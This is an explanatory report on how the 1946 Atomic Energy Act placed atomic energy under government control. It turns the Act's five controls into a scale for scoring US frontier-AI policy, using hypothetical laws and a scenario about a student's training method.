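# What a nuclear-style government trajectory for frontier AI would have looked like

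## How the United States came to control atomic energy by law

On 1 August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put all atomic energy in the United States under one civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned the explosive material of atomic bombs and the plants that produced it. It ran the government's atomic laboratories, decided who could see their secrets, and issued the licences that industry needed to use atomic energy. Officials and commentators now regularly compare the most advanced artificial intelligence with nuclear technology, and the Act is the fullest example of what nuclear-style control meant in American law.

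### Fission and fissile material

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a uranium nucleus can break into two roughly equal pieces when it absorbs a neutron. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. It also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei and so release more neutrons. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), physicists saw that such a chain reaction could supply heat and power if controlled, or produce an enormous explosion if not.

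Fissile material, which the 1946 Act calls "fissionable material", can sustain a chain reaction. The two kinds that mattered in the 1940s were uranium-235 and plutonium, and both were hard to get. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so chemists could not separate the two. Physicists had to use the difference in mass, which is barely more than one percent. Gosling reports that in 1940 a single mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by bending their paths in a magnetic field, would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram of uranium-235, and a bomb needs kilograms. Plutonium avoided this problem because it forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor and chemists can then extract it, but somebody first had to build the reactors.

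Bomb design was difficult, especially for plutonium, but one main laboratory, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, could handle it. Producing the fissile material took an industry, with separation plants on a 59,000-acre reservation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium works on nearly 400,000 acres at Hanford, Washington. The *Report to the Congress by the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, by the commission's first members (Lilienthal, Bacher and colleagues, 1947), gives the weapons' need for fissile material of considerable purity as the main reason for building both sites. A government that held the material could therefore stop anyone else from building a bomb, no matter how much they knew about the design.

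### Frontier AI, model weights and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A single one of these models can write software, answer questions about chemistry and translate a contract, whereas older systems mostly did one job each.

A model is a very large mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with more or less random weights. They run huge quantities of text and other data through the function, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and have computers shift the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. They repeat this a great many times. The finished weights hold most of what the developer has paid for. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable computers without repeating the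 training.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to complete that many. Developers shorten this time by running very large numbers of specialised chips at once, which is expensive and hard to hide.

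Like fissile material, the weights of a frontier model are expensive to produce. But anyone with access to the weights can copy them in hours, and the owner still has the original.

### The Army's programme

President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him in a letter that a very powerful bomb might be possible. Civilians ran the work for the next two and a half years, while physicists were already voluntarily withholding papers on fission. In June 1942 the Army took over, and its Corps of Engineers managed the effort as the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves.

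Groves put secrecy first, above all the rule that workers should know only what their jobs required. Civilian science administrators had adopted this rule earlier to convince the armed services that scientists could keep a secret, Quist notes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, though the Army tends to get the blame for it. Under Groves, security officers monitored official and private letters and, with the wartime Office of Censorship, reviewed 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. By August 1945 they had reportedly investigated some 400,000 employees and cleared about 600 companies, according to Relyea (1980–81) in *Information, Secrecy, and Atomic Energy*. Secrets still leaked, and the same staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, as well as about 100 cases of suspected espionage.

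Quist concludes that because so many leading academic scientists had spent the war inside the system, peacetime controls on scientific information no longer seemed unthinkable to them, as they would have in 1939.

The project's legal basis was weak, however. Lilienthal and colleagues later told Congress that it had run largely on the President's wartime powers. Those powers would not be enough for a permanent peacetime program. In a statement on 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Truman said that the government would normally publish everything about the work, but for now would withhold the production processes and the military applications. He also said he would ask Congress for a commission to control the production and use of atomic power within the United States.

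### The May-Johnson bill and the scientists' revolt

A draft law was nearly ready. In May 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, had formed a committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on the legislation that would follow. The War Department's proposal reached Congress that autumn as the May-Johnson bill, named for its House and Senate sponsors. On 3 October Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

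Groves testified for the bill in the House, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the civilians who had directed wartime science. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, they argued that the proposed commission needed its sweeping powers because only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. Several of the most eminent physicists, including Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, considered the bill acceptable.

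But the vast majority of the project's scientists opposed the bill, according to the Nuclear Museum. Many at Oak Ridge objected that it kept nuclear research under the military when free exchange of scientific information ought to resume, according to a history from Y-12, one of the plants there. Relyea adds that scientists found the bill's provisions vague, feared its security penalties, and felt betrayed by people who had assured them that it would promote progress. A group in Chicago recruited the law professor Edward Levi, who argued that the government should not use a statute to judge how research is best done. TIME's *The Guilty Men*, published at the height of the dispute, describes some scientists who thought that nationalising atomic research would be a fatal error, and who talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

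The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, a short history begun by the historian Alex Wellerstein, attributes the bill's defeat to the view that it gave the military too much power over the future of the technology. The scientists pressed this objection hard, and they had friends inside the government, including the director of the Bureau of the Budget. The bill lost support during the last months of 1945, and Truman withdrew his.

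### From McMahon's draft to the Act

The Senate had meanwhile created a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, chaired by Brien McMahon of Connecticut, a first-term senator. The committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. On 20 December 1945 McMahon introduced a substitute bill that put atomic energy under a commission of full-time civilians. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Groves opposed the bill because he thought its security provisions were weak, it gave the military too small a role, and full-time posts would deter eminent men who might serve part-time.

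McMahon's first draft would have restricted information much less than the final law did. It left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Congress found that it could not say where one stopped and the other began. For example, how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons is a question of basic physics, but the answer, which American scientists kept out of the journals during the war, also led their engineers towards building reactors with graphite.

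News of Soviet spying on atomic work in Canada and the United States broke in early 1946, while the senators were still arguing over the bill. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had left the embassy one night in 1945 with documents that exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The Canadian government detained suspects under its War Measures Act and appointed a royal commission to question them, a procedure that historyofrights.ca, a site on the history of civil liberties in Canada, describes as a way to bypass the courts.

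In Quist's account, members of Congress already doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 could protect atomic information, and the spy news reinforced that worry. They also came to believe that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable, which is a broader form of the difficulty over basic and technical information. TIME's *All Over Again*, written while the bill was in committee, reports that the committee's senators agreed that the country should keep the secret, "even though scientists insisted there was no secret to guard", and disagreed only over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

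The emphasis of the legislation moved from sharing information to controlling it. The relevant section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, as Congress passed it, is headed "Control of Information". It still includes a sentence in favour of the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms", which comes after the policy of restriction and a ban on exchanging information about industrial uses with other countries. Anyone who passed on restricted information with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death, but only if the jury recommended it. The President and the Bomb counts the heavy penalties among the late changes that thwarted some of the scientists' aims.

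The scientists did better on the question of who would be in charge. The Act created a commission of five members. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent, and they could hold no other job. The armed forces got a Military Liaison Committee, which could take disagreements to the President through the Secretaries of War and the Navy. A military officer would direct the Commission's Division of Military Application.

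### The Commission takes over

Truman named the commissioners on 28 October 1946, with David Lilienthal as chairman. They first met formally on 13 November, spent about two weeks touring the installations, and arranged the handover in December. Executive Order 9816 transferred the Manhattan Project's property and civilian staff to the Commission at midnight on 31 December.

Lilienthal and colleagues reported that the project they received had more than 5,000 direct employees, soldiers and civilians, and that its contractors employed over 50,000 more to run the installations. Its sites included Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos, the Argonne laboratory in Chicago, and research centres under construction in New York State and Ohio. The order also covered every atomic weapon, all the government's fissile material, and its patents and technical records. The Commission's share of the War Department's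 remaining money for the project was $501 million, more than half of it already committed. Private firms and universities, including General Electric, Monsanto and the University of California, continued to operate most of the sites under contract. The commissioners kept the Army's security measures in full force while they considered whether those measures were adequate.

### The five controls

The powers that Congress gave the Commission fall under five heads:

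- Information: all data on atomic weapons, on producing fissile material and on using it for power counted as Restricted Data, secret from the moment it existed unless the Commission released it.
- Material: the Commission owned all fissile material in the country, whoever had produced it, and all the plants that could make it in quantity.
- Laboratories: the Commission took over the government's atomic research facilities and had orders to conduct research in them itself, as well as to pay for research elsewhere.
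- People: nobody could work for the Commission or gain access to Restricted Data, outside emergencies and a transitional period for wartime staff, until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had reported on that person's character, associations and loyalty.
- Permission: outside research and medicine, nobody could build or export a device that used atomic energy, or use such energy at all, without a licence that the Commission could revoke and could not issue until Congress had had ninety days to consider a report on that kind of use.

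The resulting monopoly was close to complete for equipment that could produce enough fissile material for a bomb within a reasonable time, but it had real gaps below that threshold. Relyea's description of an "absolute monopoly over all aspects of atomic energy research, development, and production" is therefore a little too strong for research. Congress told the Commission to assist private research and distribute fissile material for it, and private laboratories needed no licence for research and development. They could even produce small amounts of fissile material with equipment below the threshold, although the Commission owned whatever they made.

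In 1954, a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies work on non-military atomic energy under licence, and in 1964 Congress repealed the rule that only the government could own fissile material.

### Why people compare AI with it

Writers on AI have likened it to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. Gibbons (2026) judges in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for and obtain advanced AI. In February 2025 the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

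Gibbons thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy, but that they do help show the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, such as a president with launch authority or the head of an AI company deciding to release a model. Gibbons also cites two other experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to releasing a powerful, general-purpose capability to the public.

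The phrase is also ambiguous because it can refer to either the Manhattan Project or the 1946 Act. The Manhattan Project was a crash programme in which the government spent whatever it took to build an atomic bomb before the enemy did. The 1946 Act set up a lasting peacetime system of government ownership, secrecy and licensing. With AI, a government could fund a crash programme without requiring licences for models, or do the reverse. Two people who disagree about whether Washington treats AI like nuclear technology may therefore both be right if they have different parts of this history in mind. To settle the matter, they would have to specify which controls they mean, how strict each must be, and what date they are considering.

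## How the nuclear regime is turned into a scale for scoring AI policy

According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), government control of AI is moving toward the same arrangement as government control of nuclear technology, in which the state has authority over strategic uses but doesn't own the underlying physics or mathematics. That description understates the 1946 regime, under which the Atomic Energy Commission owned all the fissile material and the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy covered some basic physics. It fits the looser regime of the 1960s much better. Checking the claim therefore requires first deciding which year's regime AI policy is supposed to be approaching and what would count as reaching it.

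This report turns each of the five controls in the 1946 Act (information, material, laboratories, people and permission) into a question about AI policy and grades the answer from 0 to 4.

### A yardstick from a history that did not happen

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some condition had been different. Historians mostly use counterfactuals to look for causes. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, Levy (2015) gives the example that a few more valid ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, and one can ask whether the United States would still have invaded Iraq.

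A counterfactual benchmark compares what Washington did about frontier AI with what a law like the 1946 Act would have required had it covered the technology. The comparison does not imply that such a law was ever likely or that it would have been wise.

The historian E. H. Carr dismissed counterfactuals as "parlour games", and Levy agrees that people are tempted to build "counterfactuals of convenience" that support what they already believe. People could defend the belief that Washington has all but nationalised the AI industry by picking only the features of the nuclear regime that AI policy shares, or the belief that it has done nothing by picking only those that AI policy lacks.

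One safeguard is to change as little of the record as possible. Suppose that Igor Gouzenko, the Soviet cipher clerk in Ottawa, had not defected in 1945. The change is small, and its effects are fairly easy to follow. There would have been no Canadian spy scare in early 1946, and Congress might have passed a law closer to McMahon's first draft, which left basic science free. But members of Congress already doubted that the existing law could protect atomic secrets, so another spy case might have pushed them toward the same restrictions a little later. Levy calls this a redirecting counterfactual, in which a later event puts history back on its old course.

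A state monopoly over frontier AI is a much bigger change than one clerk's decision. Levy warns that changes to a country's political or economic system rarely qualify as small, because whatever produced them would have changed much else too. Such changes can instead be treated as "miracle" counterfactuals, which don't explain how the imagined world arose. Levy accepts these for working out what an idea implies, but not for establishing causes in a particular case. The AI benchmark is a miracle counterfactual, though it changes only the law and leaves the companies, the chips, the published research and the foreign competitors as they were.

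Levy also requires a stated mechanism, meaning the steps from the change to its supposed result. The nuclear mechanism has few steps, since nobody could build a bomb without material that only the Commission could hand out. Each AI counterpart needs a similar mechanism, and some will fail. For example, owning the original file of a model's weights does not stop somebody else from running a copy.

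The assumptions behind the benchmark have to be compatible with one another. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, assuming that other technologies, including the car, would have replaced them. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars could also have built railways. An AI benchmark would have the same kind of flaw if it assigned ownership of every frontier model to the government but still included private investors paying for them as before.

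The last safeguard is to fix the indicators before looking at the outcome. Levy cites evidence that once people know how something ended, they think that outcome was more likely all along, and anyone scoring AI policy in December 2026 already knows what has happened since 2020. The five controls offer some protection against this bias because they come from a statute Congress passed in 1946, so AI policy could not have influenced the list. Hindsight could still influence the choice of an AI counterpart for each control.

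George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, recommend writing general questions and asking the same ones of every case. Here the questions are:

- Does the law make the knowledge secret?
- Who owns the essential material?
- Who runs the laboratories?
- Who may work on the technology and see its secrets?
- Who needs permission to build it, release it or use it?

The nuclear regime can serve as a scale for AI policy even if the two technologies are very different. Critics often object that they are too different to compare, because AI has uses across the whole economy, private companies do much of the work, AI is hard to detect, and people disagree about its dangers. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, Hatz (2025) replies that many uses of the analogy do not need close similarity, and that finding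 out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. A scale needs even less similarity, since one can ask whether a government owns a model's weights without assuming that weights behave like plutonium. The differences matter more for what a given control would achieve.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Some evidence can only refute a claim, while other evidence can only support it. In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes the two by how certain and how unique a prediction is. A prediction is certain if it must hold for the claim to be true, and unique if nothing else would plausibly produce the same evidence.

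A hoop test uses a prediction that is certain but not unique. If a murder suspect was out of town on the day, the suspect is innocent, but being in town proves very little. The claim that the American government holds a complete monopoly of fissile material, for example, can be true only if no private company owns any. The claim passes this test in 1947 and fails it after 1964, when Congress repealed the government ownership requirement, regardless of what other controls the government kept. Passing does not prove a monopoly, though, because no American company owned any separated fissile material in 1938 either, when nobody had yet made any.

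*The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012) argues that passing a hoop test supports a claim more when the required condition is rare. American industry normally owns what it makes, so the absence of any private owner once the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were running was unusual and supports the claim of a monopoly. Background checks on staff are a much easier test to pass, because secret military programmes generally have them, including programmes that buy everything from private firms.

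A smoking-gun test works the other way round, with a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect found holding a smoking gun just after the shot is very probably guilty, but most murderers are not caught like that. The nuclear equivalent is a law that makes information secret even if a private person produced it without government help. Ordinary secrecy rules protect what the government knows or has paid for. The broader kind of law is hard to explain unless the government means to control a whole field of knowledge, so finding one is strong evidence of nuclear-style control. Failing to find one is weak evidence against it, because the United States had no such law in 1945 and the Army still ran the entire atomic programme.

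Most evidence is weaker than either of these, and Van Evera calls it a straw in the wind. When a Secretary of Energy describes the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2", the remark is some evidence of the mood in Washington, but it fits both a government about to take over the laboratories and one that wants to encourage them.

### The five steps

The tests give yes-or-no answers, but most AI policy falls somewhere between no control and the 1946 Act. The scale below covers that range. It was made for this reference and has no authority outside it.

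- 0: no measure.
- 1: an advisory or voluntary measure.
- 2: a binding measure that is narrow or temporary.
- 3: a binding and general measure, with private ownership and initiative surviving.
- 4: a measure equivalent to the 1946 Act.

*Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest precedent, a tracker of pandemic policy. Trained volunteers recorded 25 kinds of policy in 185 countries for every day from 2020 to 2022, mostly on short scales like the AI scale. For schools, 0 meant open as usual, 1 open with significant precautions, 2 closed at some levels, and 3 closed at all levels. A separate marker showed whether the policy covered the whole country. The AI scale builds breadth into the steps instead, which is simpler but loses information. For example, a permanent rule for a single company and an emergency rule for the whole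 industry both score 2.

The top of the scale is tied to a particular law so that scores have a fixed reference point. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Ragin compares social science measures with the Celsius scale, on which 20 degrees means something because water freezes at 0 and boils at 100. Without such fixed points, a researcher may know that one country is more democratic than another but not whether either is a democracy. Similarly, a count of AI rules might show that government control had grown since 2022 but not whether it was anywhere near the level of the nuclear regime.

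*Getting calibration right* (2025) adds that every intermediate step needs its own definition and evidence. Hale and colleagues found the line between 0 and 1 blurry and often had to rely on the data collector's judgement. On the scale used here, a promise that companies make among themselves scores 0 unless the government asks for it or takes part, in which case it scores 1. By this rule, the physicist Leo Szilard's early efforts to get colleagues to keep fission research secret, which Hatz mentions, would score 0.

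The word "narrow", which separates a score of 2 from a 3, refers to both what a rule demands and whom it covers. The choice between 3 and 4 depends on whether private parties can still own the thing being regulated and start work on their own initiative. For secrecy and clearances, where there may be nothing to own, it depends on whether private developers still decide for themselves what to publish and whom to hire.

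A law can also score 4 with gaps like those in the 1946 Act, such as its exemption for private research, so an AI law that exempted small research models could still reach the top of the scale. A ban on all private AI research would also score 4, even though it would go further than Congress went in 1946.

The numbers are ranks, and the steps between them are not equal. Moving from 0 to 1 may take a letter to a few companies, while moving from 3 to 4 can mean ending a private industry.

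### The scoring rules

The scale counts only actions. It counts a policy from the day it takes effect, regardless of when it was announced, as the pandemic tracker generally did. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that AI was a strategic technology requiring government oversight and control in national security applications. That conclusion scores 0 because it was advice to the government and placed no requirements on developers.

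Formal law and practical effect get separate scores when they differ, so that scorers don't have to choose between them. Hale and colleagues sometimes scored practical effect and sometimes the formal rule. They counted schools as closed if official policy made opening impossible, even where schools were in theory allowed to open, but they recorded restrictions on unvaccinated people as written, regardless of enforcement. The wartime atomic programme would get a 2 in law, because it rested largely on the President's temporary powers, and a 4 in practice.

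AI controls, by contrast, may often be weaker in practice than on paper. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the 1946 Act as a precedent for classifying frontier AI research, but points out that the barriers to entry are significantly lower than for nuclear weapons and the necessary materials may be widely available. A law that made such research secret from the moment it was created could therefore score 4 on paper and much lower in practice.

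This report scores each control at the end of 2022, at the end of 2024 and in December 2026. These dates stay the same whichever year is taken as the start of AI's nuclear timetable. A rule could begin and end between two of them, so the report also records any higher score reached in between. It keeps the five scores separate until all of them are known, because adding them up requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

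The nuclear regime is scored in the same way for 1946, 1955 and 1970. The 1946 score is based on the Act as signed, because the Commission took over only at the very end of the year. Only the later scores can test the scale, because the 1946 score is 4 for every control by definition. Congress loosened the regime in 1954 and again in 1964, so if the control of material still scored 4 in 1970, the scale would be flawed.

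### A reporting rule on the scale

Suppose Congress passes a permanent law on large training runs. The law would require any company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model to notify the Department of Commerce within thirty days and report the size of the run and the results of any safety tests.

Under this invented law the company can still publish its methods, own the weights, run its own laboratory and hire whom it likes, so the law scores 0 on the first four controls. It scores 2 on permission. It is binding, permanent and applies to every company above the threshold, but its demand is narrow, because the company only has to inform the department and may carry on even if the department objects. Someone who thinks "narrow" should refer only to the companies covered would give it a 3, and the definitions cannot entirely prevent one-point disagreements like this.

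Small changes to the law would change its score. It would score 1 if the department only invited companies to report, and 3 if the department could stop a run or attach conditions to it. To score 4, the law would have to require a licence, on the terms of the 1946 Act, for building or using such a model outside research. A president's promise to introduce any of these measures would score 0.

Practice could fall short of the law. A company might train a model in two stages of 6 × 10^25 operations each, which together exceed the threshold, and argue that it need not report the model because neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. If most companies did this and the department let them, reporting would in effect be voluntary, and the law would score 2 on paper and 1 in practice.

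The dates also affect the score. If the law took effect in March 2025 and Congress repealed it in June 2026, the score would be 0 on all three dates but would peak at 2 in between.

Governments also require reports from banks and airlines that they do not intend to take over, so the reporting law is not a smoking gun for a takeover of AI companies. Even if every company reported every training run on time, the claim that the government has a monopoly on frontier models would fail its hoop test, because the companies still own the weights.

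## Information that is secret from the moment it exists

Government information ordinarily becomes secret only when an official with the authority to classify it judges that its release would harm the country and marks it as classified. In 1946, Congress removed this step for atomic energy. It made the whole subject secret in advance, including anything that private people might later discover with their own money. Apart from the 1946 Act and the 1954 Act that replaced it, Quist knew of no American statute that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

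### The text of sections 10 and 11

The definition of Restricted Data in section 10 of the 1946 Act covered "all data" on atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material for power. It applied regardless of who produced the data, who paid for the work, or whether the data had already been published. The Commission could release data only if it determined that publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security.

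Officials must therefore act to release information, but not to make it secret. Quist points out that they cannot add information to the category, only remove it, because information either meets the definition from the start or never does. Quist also notes that private researchers could produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it because they lacked a security clearance. The Act forbade passing an idea on to people without authorization, but it did not forbid having the idea.

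The criminal penalties depended on the offender's state of mind. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could be sentenced to twenty years in prison, life in prison, or death. Someone without that intent who had "reason to believe" the data would be used that way could get ten years. Disclosure was not a crime under this section if the person had neither the intent nor reason to believe this.

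Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, explains that a trial may force the government to reveal more of the secret it is trying to protect. Even when a leak involves Restricted Data, prosecutors often charge the leaker under the Espionage Act instead.

Section 16 gave the Commission a quicker remedy. If it judged that someone was about to break any provision of the Act, it could ask a court for an injunction to stop them.

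Section 11 restricted patents, which require an inventor to publish a description of the invention in return for the right to stop others from using it for some years. Congress barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. An invention that also had other uses could still be patented, but the owner had no rights against anyone who used it for either of those purposes or for atomic research. Anyone who made a discovery useful for either purpose had to send the Commission a full description within sixty days, unless a patent application already contained one. The inventor could then ask for an award, which the Commission could refuse.

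### Requests that people obeyed

The government had published much about the subject before the Act existed. In August 1945, within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Army released a technical history of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist at Princeton. The Smyth Report explained fission, chain reactions and the main routes to uranium-235 and plutonium in general terms, but left out the design of the bombs. Groves wanted the report partly to set limits on what people who had worked on the project could discuss. They could talk about what was in it and nothing more. After 1946, only the Commission could expand those limits.

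In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. Without a court order, the magazine deleted several sentences, destroyed their printing plates, and burned 3,000 copies that had already been printed.

Private companies were just as cooperative. In the mid-to-late 1960s, four of them were researching gas centrifuges, which separate uranium isotopes by spinning uranium as a gas. They had started with permits from the Commission, but according to Quist, it asked them to stop, and they did. The same question came up a few years later with a private company working on controlled fusion. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute,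 according to *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson's essay on how atomic law applies to AI.

The Department of Energy, which took over the Commission's classification powers in 1977, later became more cautious about classifying private work. Since 1998 its regulations have required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to determine, personally and in writing, that privately produced information is Restricted Data. This more or less restored, for private work, the decision to classify that Congress had removed in 1946. Quist reports that a Secretary first made such a determination in June 2001, for a laser process for separating isotopes.

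### United States v. The Progressive

The government has gone to court only once over Restricted Data against a private party who refused to comply. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates by reading public sources and interviewing scientists and government employees. In February 1979 the managing editor of *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent Morland's article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy.

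Officials replied that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer told them it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and, on 26 March, a preliminary injunction meant to last until a full trial.

The government admitted that some of the information was already public, but argued that it could still classify public information if somebody drew it together and the result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. It said the danger came from "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The defendants answered that any diligent reader could find the material, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

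Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, is more hesitant than its outcome. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a group of gifted scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists working on the chain reaction in the late 1930s, who did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing others. No nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year, though the point seems elementary now.

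Warren decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk" between two possible errors. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but this could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which could not be undone. Bethe swore, in evidence for the government, that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in Morland's manuscript, while the defence's expert drew on Bethe's own 1950 article.

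In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren said that case was different because the history was years old, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and Congress had passed no specific statute like the Atomic Energy Act. But he also held that the harm would have justified an injunction without any statute, so his ruling is a poor test of the born-secret rule. It shows that one judge would stop publication of Restricted Data after finding that it would do grave damage. It is still unknown whether a court would protect Restricted Data whose release looked harmless.

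The injunction restrained one magazine for six months, but the secret came out elsewhere. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site, physicists at the Argonne laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed it. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government gave up, and on 1 October 1979 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* without ruling on the merits. Morland's article appeared in November.

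### An AI Restricted Data clause

A clause that did for AI what section 10 did for atomic energy might run as follows:

> "AI Restricted Data" means all data on building or using AI systems as weapons, on training frontier AI models and producing their weights, and on using those weights to supply AI services. It includes data that private persons produce without public money. Data leaves this category only when the AI Commission determines that publishing it would not harm the common defence and security.

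The wording follows the three subjects of the 1946 definition. Training methods replace the methods for making fissile material, because weights are the expensive product that everything else depends on, and AI services replace atomic power. The draft mentions private data only to remove doubt, since the 1946 Act already covered it implicitly.

Read literally, the clause would cover most of the research that AI companies do and a good part of university computer science. Methods for preparing training data, spreading a training run over thousands of chips, and running a finished model cheaply would all be secret. The senators of 1946 could not separate basic from technical information about the atom, and the distinction is harder to draw for AI because people train small and enormous models by largely the same methods.

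Limiting the clause to models above some amount of training compute would not help much, because a method has no amount of compute to measure against the limit. The limit could be applied to a model's weights, since they come from a particular training run whose operations can be counted.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the 1946 definition as a precedent for its own article on restricted research. To settle where the boundary lies, the treaty would appoint a body to interpret the categories and answer researchers' questions. That is probably the best anyone could do, but researchers would have to ask an official before they knew what they could say, which comes close to needing a licence to talk about their work.

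### A student with a better training method

Suppose a graduate student, working alone with a few rented chips, finds a way of adjusting a model's weights that halves the computing needed to train it to a given standard. A company that would have used 10^26 operations to train a model could train an equally good one with 5 × 10^25. The student has no government funding, has never seen a classified document, and wants to post the method online.

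Under the clause, the method is AI Restricted Data before anyone in government has heard of it, because it concerns the training of frontier models, even though the student has only trained small ones. Working it out is not a crime, and explaining it to a friend at the next desk probably isn't either, if the student has no reason to think it will reach another country. But if the student posts it online, where foreign developers can read it, a prosecutor could argue that the student had reason to believe it would give a foreign nation an advantage. Under the 1946 penalties, that offense carries up to ten years in prison.

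If the AI law also copied section 11, the student would have sixty days to report the method to the AI Commission. Suppose the student reports it and mentions the plan to post it. An official telephones to explain the harm that posting it could do, much as the Department of Energy's general counsel telephoned *The Progressive*. After that call, the student can hardly claim to have no reason to believe that posting the method would be harmful. If the student still plans to post it, the Commission asks a court for an injunction.

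The student could also ask the Commission to release the method, and the outcome would depend heavily on the wording of the test. A method that makes frontier models cheaper for everyone also makes them cheaper for rivals, so a Commission bound by the strict 1946 test would have trouble releasing the results that other researchers most want. In 1954 Congress changed the test to "undue risk", which Quist reads as leaving more room for judgement. Under that version, the Commission could release the method if it thought the benefits were large enough. Until then, the student would have no publication or patent, and at most an award.

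It is doubtful that any of this would keep the method from a rival. A country that read Morland's article still had to build an industry before it could make a bomb, so keeping the design secret added to the delay in producing the material. By contrast, anyone with a few chips could try the student's method on a small model the same afternoon. Other people, some of them abroad, are working on the same problem, and one of them may find the same answer next month. The clause would delay rivals, but nobody could say for how long. Warren thought delay alone could justify an injunction in the case of hydrogen bombs. Whether it could for AI depends on how dangerous the next models are and what the government does with the time.

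### What Washington has restricted

With no such clause in force, American AI research developed openly. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In July 2024 Meta let anyone download the weights of a model trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Most of the secrecy that does exist was chosen by the companies. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training method without any official telling it to, citing both competition and safety.

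In December 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden administration officials had said in meetings that the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. His account is disputed, and no published order or bill of the time contains a plan to do this. Even if the officials said exactly what he reported, they were only describing what a government could do.

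The same administration made its one attempt to control AI knowledge by regulation a few weeks later, and it was far narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad. The bureau said it chose weights because the basic designs of models and their supporting code are often already public, or are easier to reconstruct than a new set of weights is to train. The rule did not restrict methods, so the graduate student could have posted the paper.

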